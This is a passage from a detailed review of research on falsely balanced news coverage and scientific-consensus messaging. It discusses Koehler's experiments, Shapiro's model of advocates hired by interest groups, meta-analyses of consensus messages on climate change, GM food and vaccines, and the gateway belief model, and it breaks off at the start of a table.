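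Koehler suggests tests for the other three explanations. Researchers could test for neglect of selection by varying conditions known to affect how far people correct a first impression. They could test the mental split by showing comments in proportion to the experts' actual views, and the role of conflict by reminding readers that the journalist deliberately picked experts who disagree. But the reminder should also help people allow for selection, so a positive result would fit both accounts. Showing the count with only the dissenter's comment might separate them better. If people neglect selection, a lone dissenter should lower perceived agreement at least as much as the pair does, but if the conflict between the two comments causes the effect, a lone dissenter should lower it less.

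### Later evidence on the explanations

Later experiments test these explanations only indirectly. Schmid and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 887 students watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for a fictional disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination facing three opponents, and others saw five advocates facing one. If an evenly divided panel misled viewers, the five-to-one panel should have protected them. They found no evidence that it reduced the damage to attitudes or intentions, even though about four in five participants in the last two experiments remembered exactly how many advocates there were.

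This counts somewhat against the mental split, but five people against one still form two camps. In the first two experiments only one person on each side spoke, and in the third the speakers divided the same arguments among themselves, so the balance of what viewers heard hardly changed. The students also did not estimate how many experts agreed, which is what Koehler's explanations are about.

Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, tested a format closer to the proportional display Koehler proposed. They showed some participants silhouettes of 100 experts, ten at a time, each marked as agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. Others read the same information as a percentage, such as "97% of climate scientists agree". Among 161 British participants, the format made no reliable difference. Among 300 Americans,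 the silhouettes raised perceived consensus more than the percentage did, but had no reliably greater effect on belief in the claims.

The American result would make sense if people form a mental picture of the experts and the silhouettes give them one with the right proportions. But the silhouettes also took longer to view, and nobody in these experiments read opposing quotations. Harris and colleagues had a different reason for choosing the format. People tend to give too much weight to small percentages they read, such as the 3% of scientists who dissent. That tendency cannot explain Koehler's result, because his control group read the same percentages.

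In their second experiment, Betsch and colleagues varied the number of stories about adverse events but kept the proportion of such stories constant, and judgments did not change. They conclude that people extract a proportion from the individual cases they read. In a news story that quotes one expert on each side, that proportion is half. The finding fits both the mental split and the neglect of selection, because in both cases the reader takes the two quotations as a guide to the whole group.

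Betsch and colleagues also considered whether people use such stories only because they assume an experimenter would not show them irrelevant material. They found no evidence that this explains the whole effect. The same worry applies to Study 2, because Koehler first asked the balance group which commenter seemed more knowledgeable, and so implied that the comments mattered.

News audiences can often reasonably assume that a quotation is there for a reason. Terzian argues that a respected broadcaster who invites a dissenter gives the audience evidence that the dissenter is credible and the dispute genuine. Listeners who conclude that the question is open may therefore be reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence. This reasoning explains little of what Koehler found, because he disclosed the count and the method of selection, but it could matter a good deal when an audience knows neither.

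How the count is presented may matter too. In Study 2, the percentages appeared in a plain table, while each comment appeared beside the outline of a person. *The effect of popular exemplars and expert account base-rate information* reports an experiment in which about 1,000 people watched fictional television news items about public opinion. Figures on the overall distribution of opinion had a larger effect on viewers when an expert spoke them aloud. Koehler's comments might therefore lose some of their advantage over the count if an expert presented the count in person.

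### Limits of the studies

Koehler recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They answered straight after reading, so the studies cannot show whether the effect lasts. In The Narwhal's *We’re easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows*, Koehler says that he had climate change in mind when he began, but none of his studies used a scientific topic. He thinks the effect could be weaker or stronger with one. People might give more weight to credentials and dismiss a lone dissenter, or they might more readily take any conflict as proof that the experts are divided.

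Probably few participants had strong opinions about the economic statements, and nobody could have had any about unnamed films. Strong opinions might change the result, because people judge consensus partly by what they already believe. Hew, Rottman and Horne (2025), in *The Language of Doubt Impacts Consensus Judgements*, gave participants factual and moral claims and the percentage of the public who agreed with each. Participants' judgments of whether there was a consensus depended largely on that percentage and on their own prior beliefs, but prior belief mattered little when they were asked whether consensus was lacking.

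*Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* describes survey experiments around the 2020 US presidential election in which falsely balanced reports also largely failed to change beliefs about voter fraud, a highly partisan question. However, those experiments measured belief in fraud, not perceived consensus. The balanced article that Cook and colleagues tested did lower perceived consensus on climate change, which is also politically divisive, so strong opinions do not always prevent the effect.

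## What can a rational reader learn if every report gives two sides?

Koehler's participants made a mistake in reasoning, because they let two hand-picked comments sway them even though they knew how many experts were on each side. But balanced reports can also leave a perfectly rational reader with no idea what the experts think. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) proves this with a mathematical model in which interest groups place their own experts in the news.

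### The model

The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether human emissions are warming the planet. A voter starts out thinking each answer equally likely and has to choose a policy between 0 and 1. The ideal policy is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and the voter's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the ideal. The voter's best choice is therefore the probability they assign to yes, so someone who is 95% sure the answer is yes chooses 0.95.

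The experts are either unanimous and right or evenly split. The chance that a randomly chosen expert is right is γ (gamma). The experts are then unanimous with probability 2γ − 1 and split with probability 2(1 − γ). If γ is 0.95, they are unanimous 90% of the time and split 10% of the time, so a randomly chosen expert is right with probability 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Questions that data can settle, such as whether the Earth has warmed in recent decades, have a high γ.

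Two interested parties want opposite policies. Each knows what the experts think and can pay one of them to be its advocate. An expert who contradicts colleagues loses professional standing, and the party has to compensate the expert for that loss. The payment is H if all the experts disagree with the party, L/2 if they are split and nothing if they all agree with it, where L is smaller than H. Both H and L are measured relative to what a party would gain if the policy moved from 0 to 1, so doubling that gain has the same effect as halving H and L.

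A journalist asks one random expert for an opinion, then asks the party on the other side for a reply. If that party has an advocate, the journalist reports both opinions without revealing which came from the random expert. Otherwise, the journalist reports only the random expert's opinion. The voter knows γ, the prices and the journalist's routine, and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

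### Three possible outcomes

Shapiro looks for equilibria, in which the voter interprets reports correctly and neither party could gain by changing its hiring. If both parties follow the same rule and neither acts at random, only three equilibria are possible.

In one equilibrium, no party hires an advocate. Each report contains one random expert's opinion, and the voter chooses γ or 1 − γ. A party that did hire an advocate could turn an unfavourable report into a two-sided one, and the voter might then choose ½. The party would gain γ − ½ each time the journalist called. When the experts are split, the journalist calls each party only half the time, but the price is also halved, to L/2, so no party gains by hiring as long as L is at least γ − ½.

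Alternatively, the parties may hire only when the experts are split. This is the best outcome for the voter, because a report is then two-sided exactly when the experts are not unanimous. Turning a one-sided report into a two-sided one is now worth ½ to a party, so the parties will behave this way only if ½ covers L but not H.

Finally, both parties may always have an advocate. Every report then has two sides, so the voter learns nothing and chooses ½. If a one-sided report did appear, the voter could take it as proof, so a party that dropped its advocate could lose as much as ½. Each party therefore keeps paying for its advocate as long as H is no more than ½.

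| What the parties do | Condition | Voter's expected loss | Loss if γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hire | L ≥ γ − ½ | γ(1 − γ) | 0.0475 |
| Hire only when experts are split | H ≥ ½ ≥ L | ½(1 − γ) | 0.025 |
| Always hire | H ≤ ½ | ¼ | 0.25 |

A voter with no information chooses 0.5 and loses 0.5², or 0.25, whatever the truth is. A voter who hears one random expert loses 0.05² with probability 0.95 and 0.95² with probability 0.05, for an average loss of 0.0475. A voter who knows how expert opinion is distributed loses nothing 90% of the time and 0.25 the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.025.

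For some prices, more than one of these outcomes is possible. But if H is below ½ and L is below γ − ½ (0.45 when γ is 0.95), every report has two sides. Shapiro proves that the voter then learns nothing, even if the parties can act at random or follow different rules.

Higher stakes can either lower or raise the voter's expected loss. If γ is 0.95, H is 1.2 and L is 0.6, nobody hires and the expected loss is 0.0475. If the stakes double, H falls to 0.6 and L to 0.3. The parties now hire only when the experts are split, which cuts the loss to 0.025. At two and a half times the original stakes, H is 0.48 and L is 0.24, and the loss rises to 0.25.

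### Why a likelier consensus can leave the public less informed

When H is 0.48 and L is 0.24, reports stop being informative in two steps. Suppose nobody hires at first. A one-sided report moves the voter to 0.95 or 0.05, so a party can gain 0.45 by making it two-sided. That is more than L but less than H, so the parties start hiring when the experts are split, but not yet against a united profession. One-sided reports now appear only when the experts are unanimous, so the voter starts to treat them as proof. The gain from preventing one then rises to 0.5, which is more than H, so the parties hire against a united profession too.

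If γ were only 0.7, a one-sided report would move the voter only to 0.7 or 0.3. Preventing that report would be worth 0.2, which is less than L, so nobody would need to hire. The voter's expected loss would be 0.21 instead of 0.25, even though the experts would be unanimous only 40% of the time. Everyone hiring would still be a possible outcome, however, so with weaker evidence the voter might learn something but would not be certain to.

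Shapiro concludes that more scientific ambiguity would help the public on issues like climate change, because interest groups would have less reason to challenge the experts. Judging by his formulas, the help would be slight when stakes are very high. If H is below ½, the lowest loss without hiring is ¼ − L², at γ = ½ + L. That loss is about 0.19 when L is 0.24, but 0.2475 when L is 0.05, which is barely better than knowing nothing.

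*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2016), the published version of the paper, reaches a weaker result with a different model. In this model, the journalist knows the facts, γ is the probability that the facts clearly favour one side, and a party can pay to make a claim that the voter cannot distinguish from a fact. When the parties make such claims only some of the time, better evidence (a higher γ) leaves the voter no better or worse informed, because the parties make just enough extra claims to cancel the improvement. The gap between what the voter knows and what the voter could know therefore widens.

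### Competition, reputation and partisan news

The collapse requires two competing parties. If only the "no" side could hire advocates, a two-sided report would reveal that the random expert had said yes, so hiring would achieve nothing. When both sides can hire advocates, the voter cannot tell which opinion came from an advocate.

Shapiro explains why a neutral journalist who notices the problem may still keep calling the other side. Suppose a few journalists secretly favour one party. They call the other side only when they dislike what the random expert said, so a one-sided report makes the voter suspect bias. Neutral journalists can avoid suspicion by always calling. But if no journalist calls, the parties have no reason to hire, and no journalist has a reason to start calling. The norm can therefore differ between countries even if journalists everywhere have the same motives.

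The same worry can stop a journalist from explaining who the dissenters are. Shapiro cites a 1998 *Los Angeles Times* article reporting that 1997 had been the warmest year of the century. Its subheading said that some people remained sceptical, but only the eighth paragraph described the sceptics as an organisation of mostly retired academics. Putting that in the subheading would have informed more readers, but it would also have made the newspaper appear to have an environmentalist agenda.

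Shapiro also finds that an openly partisan journalist can inform the voter better than a balanced one. If an outlet known to favour the "no" side reports both views, the voter can infer that its randomly chosen expert said yes, since otherwise it would have reported only the "no" view. He notes that Fox News was far more likely than the left-leaning MSNBC to present equal numbers of climate advocates and sceptics, as one would expect if the science favoured the advocates.

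This result assumes that even a partisan journalist must report what the random expert said. Real outlets can leave the mainstream expert out. In the newspaper counts by McAllister and colleagues, Canada's *National Post* published more than twice as many one-sided contrarian articles as balanced ones. A reader who trusted the model would have taken those articles as good evidence that the experts rejected human-caused warming.

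### The evidence for the model

If balanced news teaches people nothing about climate change, regular newspaper readers should know no more about it than other people. In a 2006 survey that Shapiro analyses, 71% of daily readers and 68% of other people said there was solid evidence of warming. The difference was not statistically significant overall, and it was small among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Regular readers did better on an uncontroversial question. In a 2008 survey, 61% of them knew which party had a majority in the House of Representatives, compared with 43% of other people.

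Another of Shapiro's comparisons fits less well. In a 2013 survey, 65% of people who followed the news closely could name the gas that most scientists believe causes temperatures to rise, compared with 52% of other respondents. Shapiro groups this with uncontroversial facts such as what sunscreen protects against, but the question is about what climate scientists think. People who followed the news seem to have learned something about scientists' views, although they could know which gas scientists blame and still doubt that scientists agree. They may also differ from other people in education or interest, so none of these gaps shows what the news itself taught them.

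Comparisons between countries also point in the direction he expects.

| | Germany | Italy | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who attribute rising temperatures to human activity, 2010 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| Newspaper articles mentioning sceptical scientists, 2000–2010 | 2% | No figure | 17% | 24% |
| Journalists who define objectivity as expressing each side's position fairly, 1990–1992 | 21% | 28% | 31% | 40% |

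The journalists answered before most of this coverage appeared, so public doubt about climate change probably did not cause their views about balance. But four countries are far too few to rule out other explanations.

The ozone layer offers a contrast. In the 1970s, scientists found evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol sprays, were destroying ozone. Substitutes were cheap and available for many uses. Manufacturers ran a publicity campaign, but academics and government officials dominated the coverage. Consumers switched sprays, and the United States banned non-essential uses before the end of the decade. This episode makes it hard to blame American doubts about climate change on general hostility to environmental rules, and it fits the prediction that reporting is clearer when the stakes are low.

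From 1998 to 2006, nearly a third of British newspaper articles on the MMR vaccine's supposed link with autism gave arguments on both sides, and in one survey 53% of British adults thought the two sides had equal evidence. But this case fits the model less well, because many of the campaigners had little money at stake. Shapiro suggests that personal conviction can motivate a party as strongly as profit. That may be true, but it makes the model harder to test, because one can then explain almost any persistent campaign by saying that its members cared a great deal.

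A survey of climate journalists by Brüggemann and Engesser, which Shapiro cites, provides stronger support. Only 14% thought sceptics had important alternative viewpoints, but more than a third thought sceptics should get equal treatment. So at least some journalists favoured equal treatment for views they did not take seriously, which one would not expect if they were merely unsure of the science.

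Shapiro concedes that a voter who never learns anything "clearly goes too far", and his model does not describe how beliefs change over time. In later newspaper counts, balanced articles became rare even though the money at stake in climate policy remained enormous. The model allows for this, since journalists might all stop contacting the other side, but it also does not predict when or why they would.

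### What a broadcaster's choice implies

Shapiro's voter knows exactly how the journalist works, but Terzian considers audiences who know much less and have to treat the broadcaster's choices as evidence. Suppose a newspaper quotes two art historians who disagree about whether a painting is authentic, but does not mention that nearly all their colleagues reject the method one of them used. A reader who knows nothing about art should suspend judgment, as they would if the two were equally reliable, because nothing in the article distinguishes them.

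An invitation from a respected broadcaster also makes a dissenter seem credible. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of other evidence or the reliability of the people assessing it. Terzian, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, argues that a good reply from the other guest does little to weaken this evidence. The reply may refute the dissenter's arguments, but the broadcaster still thought the dissenter worth inviting.

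Ordinary rules of conversation lead to the same conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to give them as much relevant information as they need and no more. Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a listener who hears both looks for the reason the broadcaster aired them. The obvious reason is that both deserve consideration or that experts disagree. The broadcaster might have wanted to expose the dissenter as incompetent, but only listeners who already know the science could work that out. Because broadcasters can foresee that listeners will misread the broadcast, Terzian considers them reckless or negligent, though not deliberately deceptive.

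In a footnote, Terzian says only that a balanced report implies that both sides have passed some minimum threshold of credibility and that the question is still open. A listener could accept this and still think most experts are on one side, so the argument does not justify inferring that the experts are evenly split. For a question like "Is climate change real?", it is wrong to conclude even that both sides are credible and the question is open.

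### When a two-sided report is evidence

Whether a reader should take a two-sided report as a sign of disagreement depends on how often such reports appear when the experts agree. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts are split, and expects a two-sided report whenever they are. Let *q* be the chance of a two-sided report when the experts agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are split, given a two-sided report, is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

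| Chance of a two-sided report when experts are unanimous (*q*) | Probability that experts are split, after a two-sided report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |

A reader who knows that balance is automatic should ignore it and stay at 10%. The same is true of any format that requires equal room for two sides, including a debate between two AI systems, although the arguments themselves may still be informative. A reader who thinks the journalist chose to include a second side because the experts disagree should change their mind a great deal. Shapiro and Terzian do not contradict each other, because they describe readers with different beliefs about *q*.

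Terzian assumes that audiences know journalists try to be neutral. A reader who knows that journalists take no side in the disputes they cover may still put *q* well below 1, if she believes that they cover only serious disputes. One definition of balance that Terzian quotes applies only to "legitimate spokespersons" in a "significant dispute", and a reader who thought editors followed it would put *q* near 0. In 2022, however, the BBC's director of editorial policy said that even people who think the Earth is flat should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately. A reader who took this as a description of how the BBC chooses guests should infer little from a dissenter's appearance.

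Reporters don't give two sides on every topic. Shapiro points out that most scientific findings, such as a comet hitting the Sun, get uncontroversial coverage. A second side in a story like that would be fairly good evidence of real disagreement, because nobody has much reason to pay for it. In a story about carbon taxes, a second side could just as easily reflect the money at stake.

The two kinds of reader also end up with different beliefs. In Shapiro's model with γ at 0.95, a voter who sees only two-sided reports still thinks it 90% likely that the experts are unanimous, so they have no false impression of controversy, but they don't know which answer the experts support. Real people seem more like the audience Terzian describes. In a 2004 American poll that Shapiro cites, 52% of those with an opinion said scientists were divided on global warming, and 45% said scientists agreed it was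 real. Hardly anyone thought scientists agreed it was not real. This suggests that the public's mistake was to underestimate how far scientists agreed, though the poll does not show that balanced news was responsible.

The experiments suggest that readers treat balance as some evidence of expert disagreement, but not as proof. The balanced climate article that Cook and colleagues tested lowered perceived consensus by about five points, though its contrarian claims may explain some of that drop. Readers who thought balance was automatic would have had no reason to change their estimates because of the format, while readers who thought it a sure sign of division should have lowered theirs much further. A more direct test would be to tell some readers, truthfully, that a publication quotes an opponent in every story, and compare their estimates of expert agreement with those of readers who did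 not know this.

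## Does telling people that experts agree change what they believe?

A consensus message, such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming", usually raises people's estimates of how many experts agree. Their own beliefs also move toward the experts' view, but only about a fifth as far, and support for climate policy hardly changes. The best evidence that such a message can change behaviour comes from a Czech trial in which people who learned what doctors thought of COVID-19 vaccines were more likely to get vaccinated.

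### The average of 43 experiments

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average. It covers 43 randomised experiments and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before starting. Of the experiments, 33 were about climate change, eight about genetically modified (GM) food and two about vaccination. In each, researchers told some participants that scientists agree and did not tell others. The effects are given as Hedges's *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for small samples.

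| | Perceived consensus | Belief in the fact itself |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 37 | 40 |
| Participants | 32,398 | 33,985 |
| Average effect (*g*) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.42 to 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Range in which a new experiment's effect would probably fall | −0.22 to 1.32 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Chance that a random person who saw the message scores higher than one who did not | 65% | 53% |

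The last row assumes that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The percentage there would be 50% if the message had no effect.

Without a message, participants thought on average that about 69% of scientists agreed. If their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is fairly typical, an effect of 0.55 standard deviations would raise that average by 11 points, to about 80%. The increase is about twice the drop that Cook and colleagues found after a balanced climate article, but the average would still be well short of 97%. The effect on belief is much smaller. If half of the people who saw no message scored above some point on a belief scale, about 55% of those who saw the message would.

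Part of the larger effect may be recall, because van Stekelenburg and colleagues looked only at answers given straight after the message. Someone who has just read that 97% of climate scientists agree can repeat the number without thinking much about it. But recall doesn't explain all of the effect, since perceived consensus was still higher a week or two later in two vaccine experiments described below.

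The averages may also be a little too high. In five experiments, the researchers excluded participants who failed a check on the message itself. Without those experiments, the effect on perceived consensus falls to 0.44. The few preregistered experiments also had smaller average effects, 0.36 for perceived consensus and 0.08 for belief, though the difference from the other experiments could be due to chance. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

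The effects on perceived consensus were almost identical for climate change and GM food, and the effects on belief were similar, at 0.12 for climate change and 0.16 for GM food. An earlier experiment by van Stekelenburg suggests a larger difference between the two topics. Participants read an explanation of what a scientific consensus is, and then read what most scientists think about a particular subject. According to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, this corrected false beliefs about the safety of GM food but worked less well for climate change. The reason may be that fewer people have a settled opinion about GM food.

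Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a message that stated it as a number than after reading one without a number.

### Larger tests on climate change

Most of this research was done in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) tested the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries on six continents. The researchers divided them into three groups of about 3,500. One group read the 97% message, a second read that message and also that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither.

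| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The pattern is the same as in the meta-analysis. Even the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect on support for public action, the outcome campaigners care about most, is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding the 88% figure made no useful difference, perhaps because participants already estimated that agreement at 84%.

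Večkalov and colleagues recruited participants through social media, and their samples were not representative. Of the participants, 68% had a degree, and the national samples ranged from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Before reading the message, participants already estimated the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change at 85% on average, so a less informed public might learn more from it. The message also had a smaller effect on people who had heard it before. This weakens the case that a campaign could turn a small effect into a large one through repetition, although repetition may still help where people keep hearing the opposite.

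In a newer and even larger American experiment, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 people (*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*). Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

One of the consensus messages raised belief in climate change by about 3.1 points, more than any other message, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. That is about 14% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. But the message also reduced donations by about 4 points. According to ScienceUpFirst's note on the megastudy, the most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about fake debates. If this was the same message, we cannot credit all 3.1 points to the statement that scientists agree.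 The fall in donations is harder to explain, and one negative result among ten messages could be a fluke.

### Do the messages backfire among sceptics?

Critics of consensus messages argue that people who distrust climate scientists will resent being told what those scientists think. Psychologists call this reactance. It typically involves anger and a search for counterarguments when someone seems to be trying to change one's mind. Strong enough reactance could leave people further from the scientific view than if they had never heard the message.

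*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) describes a dispute over whether consensus messages cause reactance, which is resistance to perceived pressure. In 2019, Ma and colleagues reported that a consensus message caused reactance in climate sceptics, especially Republicans and independents, and that sceptics who felt more reactance supported climate policy less. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the messages do not cause reactance, although they too found that conservatives considered them more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart then tried both research designs and again found reactance, mainly among Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that the political difference was small.

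None of these studies reported whether the message lowered support for climate policy overall. Ma and colleagues estimated only the part of the effect caused by reactance, and a message can annoy people while also persuading them. Rode, Dent and Ditto therefore pooled 20 American experiments, with 19,200 participants in total, and compared the message's overall effect across political groups on climate attitudes, including belief, worry, perceived risk and support for policy.

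| Group | Effect on climate attitudes (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 |

The difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, but 20 experiments are too few to detect a small difference. The messages may well be less effective with conservatives, though the interval for conservatives almost rules out a backfire on average. Other kinds of climate message had similarly small effects on both groups.

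But not all conservatives are climate sceptics. If the message persuades moderate conservatives and alienates a smaller number of committed sceptics, the average effect could still be positive. Rode, Dent and Ditto acknowledge that pooled data can hide such cases. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues also found no political difference, but their evidence is weaker because they compared whole samples by how conservative each was, and the samples did not vary much.

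The 27-country test measured each participant's politics and trust in climate scientists. People on the right and people with little trust raised their estimates of the consensus more than others, mainly because they started lower. But Večkalov and colleagues add that if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start with an estimate of 75%, the left-leaning person will probably raise it more. So sceptics may resist the message somewhat and still learn more from it. This comparison covers only perceived consensus, and gives little evidence about whether sceptics changed their own views on the climate.

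A negative result in a single country may be due to chance. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested several climate messages in 63 countries. Emphasising the consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania but lowered it by 5% in Canada, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). With 63 countries tested, chance alone would produce some negative results. The 27-country test, which included Canada, found evidence that the effect on support for public action did not differ between countries.

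### Vaccines

The meta-analysis includes only two vaccination experiments, too few for a useful average, so the individual trials matter more. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, by van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, describes an online experiment with 206 American adults in 2015. Some saw a pie chart showing that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Others saw one showing that 90% agree that all parents should be required to vaccinate their children, and a third group saw both statements. The control group saw no chart.

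| Outcome | Control group (43 people) | Saw a chart (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus that vaccines are safe | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Belief in evidence that vaccines cause autism (1–7) | 3.07 | 2.15 |
| Concern about the risks of vaccines (1–7) | 3.51 | 2.93 |
| Support for vaccines (1–7) | 5.66 | 6.21 |

Belief about autism changed by about half a standard deviation, far more than the average effect on belief in the meta-analysis. But the control group was so small that its averages are imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the true rise in perceived consensus could be from about half a point to 11 points. The paper reports all four differences as significant at the 0.01 level, but the same standard errors suggest that the fall in concern could easily be due to chance.

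People who saw only the chart about requiring vaccination estimated agreement on safety at 90.6% on average, although their chart did not mention safety. They may have reasoned that doctors would require only a safe vaccine, or they may have repeated the number they had just seen. That chart also reported views on a policy, on which experts have less authority than on safety.

Two larger experiments in Poland did not find the same benefits. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, told some participants that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe, and told a control group that 97% consider oral hygiene essential for dental health. In the first experiment, with 612 people analysed, the vaccine message raised perceived consensus by nearly 10 points relative to the control, and by about 7 points a week later. It had no consistent effect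 on worry about the vaccine, belief that it works or support for vaccination policies. The second experiment, with 1,051 people, also found higher perceived consensus but no reliable change in attitudes or in intentions to get vaccinated.

These results are less discouraging than they look, because the experiments could easily have missed an effect on belief as small as the average in the meta-analysis. In the first experiment, that would have been only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Czarnek and Kossowska also found no sign that asking people the same questions before and after the message had weakened its effect, a problem that *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* reported for medicinal cannabis. The vaccine message may have caused some reactance. They found no evidence that reactance made the message less effective, but the message barely changed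 attitudes anyway, so there was little effect to reduce.

The Czech trial, reported in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), measured behaviour. The researchers first surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines. They then asked 2,101 adults, broadly representative of the population, to guess that figure. The average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. In March 2021, when 9% of these adults had been vaccinated, the researchers showed a random half of them three charts of how many doctors trusted the vaccines, wanted to be vaccinated and would recommend vaccination to patients.

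Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts gave an estimate of how many doctors trusted the vaccines that was 5 points higher than the control group's. From July to November, when every adult could get a vaccine, 70–75% of the control group had been vaccinated, and the rate was about 4 points higher among people who had seen the charts (the main estimates were 3.5 and 4.4 points, depending on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for). Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the true effect could be as small as half a point or as large as 7 points. False reporting is unlikely to explain the difference, because when a different polling company asked the same people about their vaccination status, only two who had claimed to be vaccinated contradicted themselves.

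The Czech and Polish studies differed in two ways that might explain the results, though neither explanation has been tested directly. The Czech charts showed what doctors planned to do as well as what they thought, and a doctor who wants the vaccine is probably more persuasive than one who only calls it safe. The Czech participants also saw the charts before most of them could get a vaccine. In Poland, vaccines had been freely available for months and nearly half the population was still unvaccinated, so many of the unvaccinated may already have made up their minds.

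Bartoš and colleagues suspect that balanced reporting is partly why the public underestimated doctors' trust, but they had no data on what participants had read or watched. The trial shows that correcting this mistake can change behaviour, whatever led people to make it.

### A sentence inside a news article

Most experiments show the consensus message on its own, whereas newspaper readers would normally see it within an article. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, put it near the end of an Associated Press story about climate change making beer more expensive. They divided 1,048 Americans among four groups. The control group answered the questions before reading anything.

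| What the group read first | Perceived consensus | Belief in climate change (1–7) | Support for action (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9% | 5.04 | 5.34 |
| Article without the consensus | 80.9% | 5.13 | 5.52 |
| Article with the consensus | 84.6% | 5.16 | 5.52 |
| Consensus message alone | 86.1% | 5.08 | 5.37 |

The two added sentences raised perceived consensus by 3.7 points compared with the same article without them. This is a cleaner test than most of those on balanced articles because the rest of the text was identical. The message alone did 1.5 points better than the added sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough, however, that the message alone could still have been about 4 points better, or roughly twice as effective. The message shown alone also carried the logo of a well-known scientific association, which may have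 helped.

Neither version had a significant effect on belief in climate change or support for action. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or larger, which is twice the average effect on belief in the meta-analysis. In an earlier pilot study of 472 students, those who read an article mentioning the consensus believed in climate change more than those who read nothing, but the study found no difference in support for action. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues suggest that some conservatives accept that scientists agree without being convinced themselves, while many liberals already believe in climate change without knowing exactly how many scientists agree.

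They also found no sign of a backfire among conservatives, so an editor has little reason to leave such a sentence out. But participants had to stay on the article's page for at least a minute, and ordinary readers often stop before the second-to-last paragraph. The beer article also quoted nobody who denied the consensus. In the experiment in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message lost most of its benefit when people also saw the misleading petition claiming there is no consensus.

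## Does perceived consensus work as a gateway to other beliefs?

The gateway belief model is the theory that a change in perceived consensus changes personal beliefs and worry, which then change support for action. The experiments so far fit this theory but do not prove it. A consensus message raises perceived consensus a lot and strengthens other climate beliefs a little, and people who raise their estimate of scientific agreement most also tend to change their other beliefs most. But researchers could randomly assign only the message, not what people concluded from it about scientists, so the message may have changed the other beliefs in some other way.

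If perceived consensus drives other beliefs, a falsely balanced report that makes experts look divided also weakens belief in what the experts say. Otherwise, the report might reduce only perceived consensus.

### The chain from message to support

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experimental test of the model. In the model, a message about the scientific consensus changes perceived consensus, which then affects the belief that climate change is happening, the belief that humans cause it, and worry about it. Each of the two beliefs also affects worry, and both beliefs and worry affect support for action. Perceived consensus counts as the gateway because the message influences the other beliefs, worry and support for action only through it.

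Their experiment had 1,104 American participants. Most read one of ten versions of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and the rest read unrelated news stories. Everyone answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the analysis used the change in each person's answers. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans. Half read one sentence giving the 97% figure, and the other half sorted words.

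| Link | 2015 estimate | 2019 estimate |
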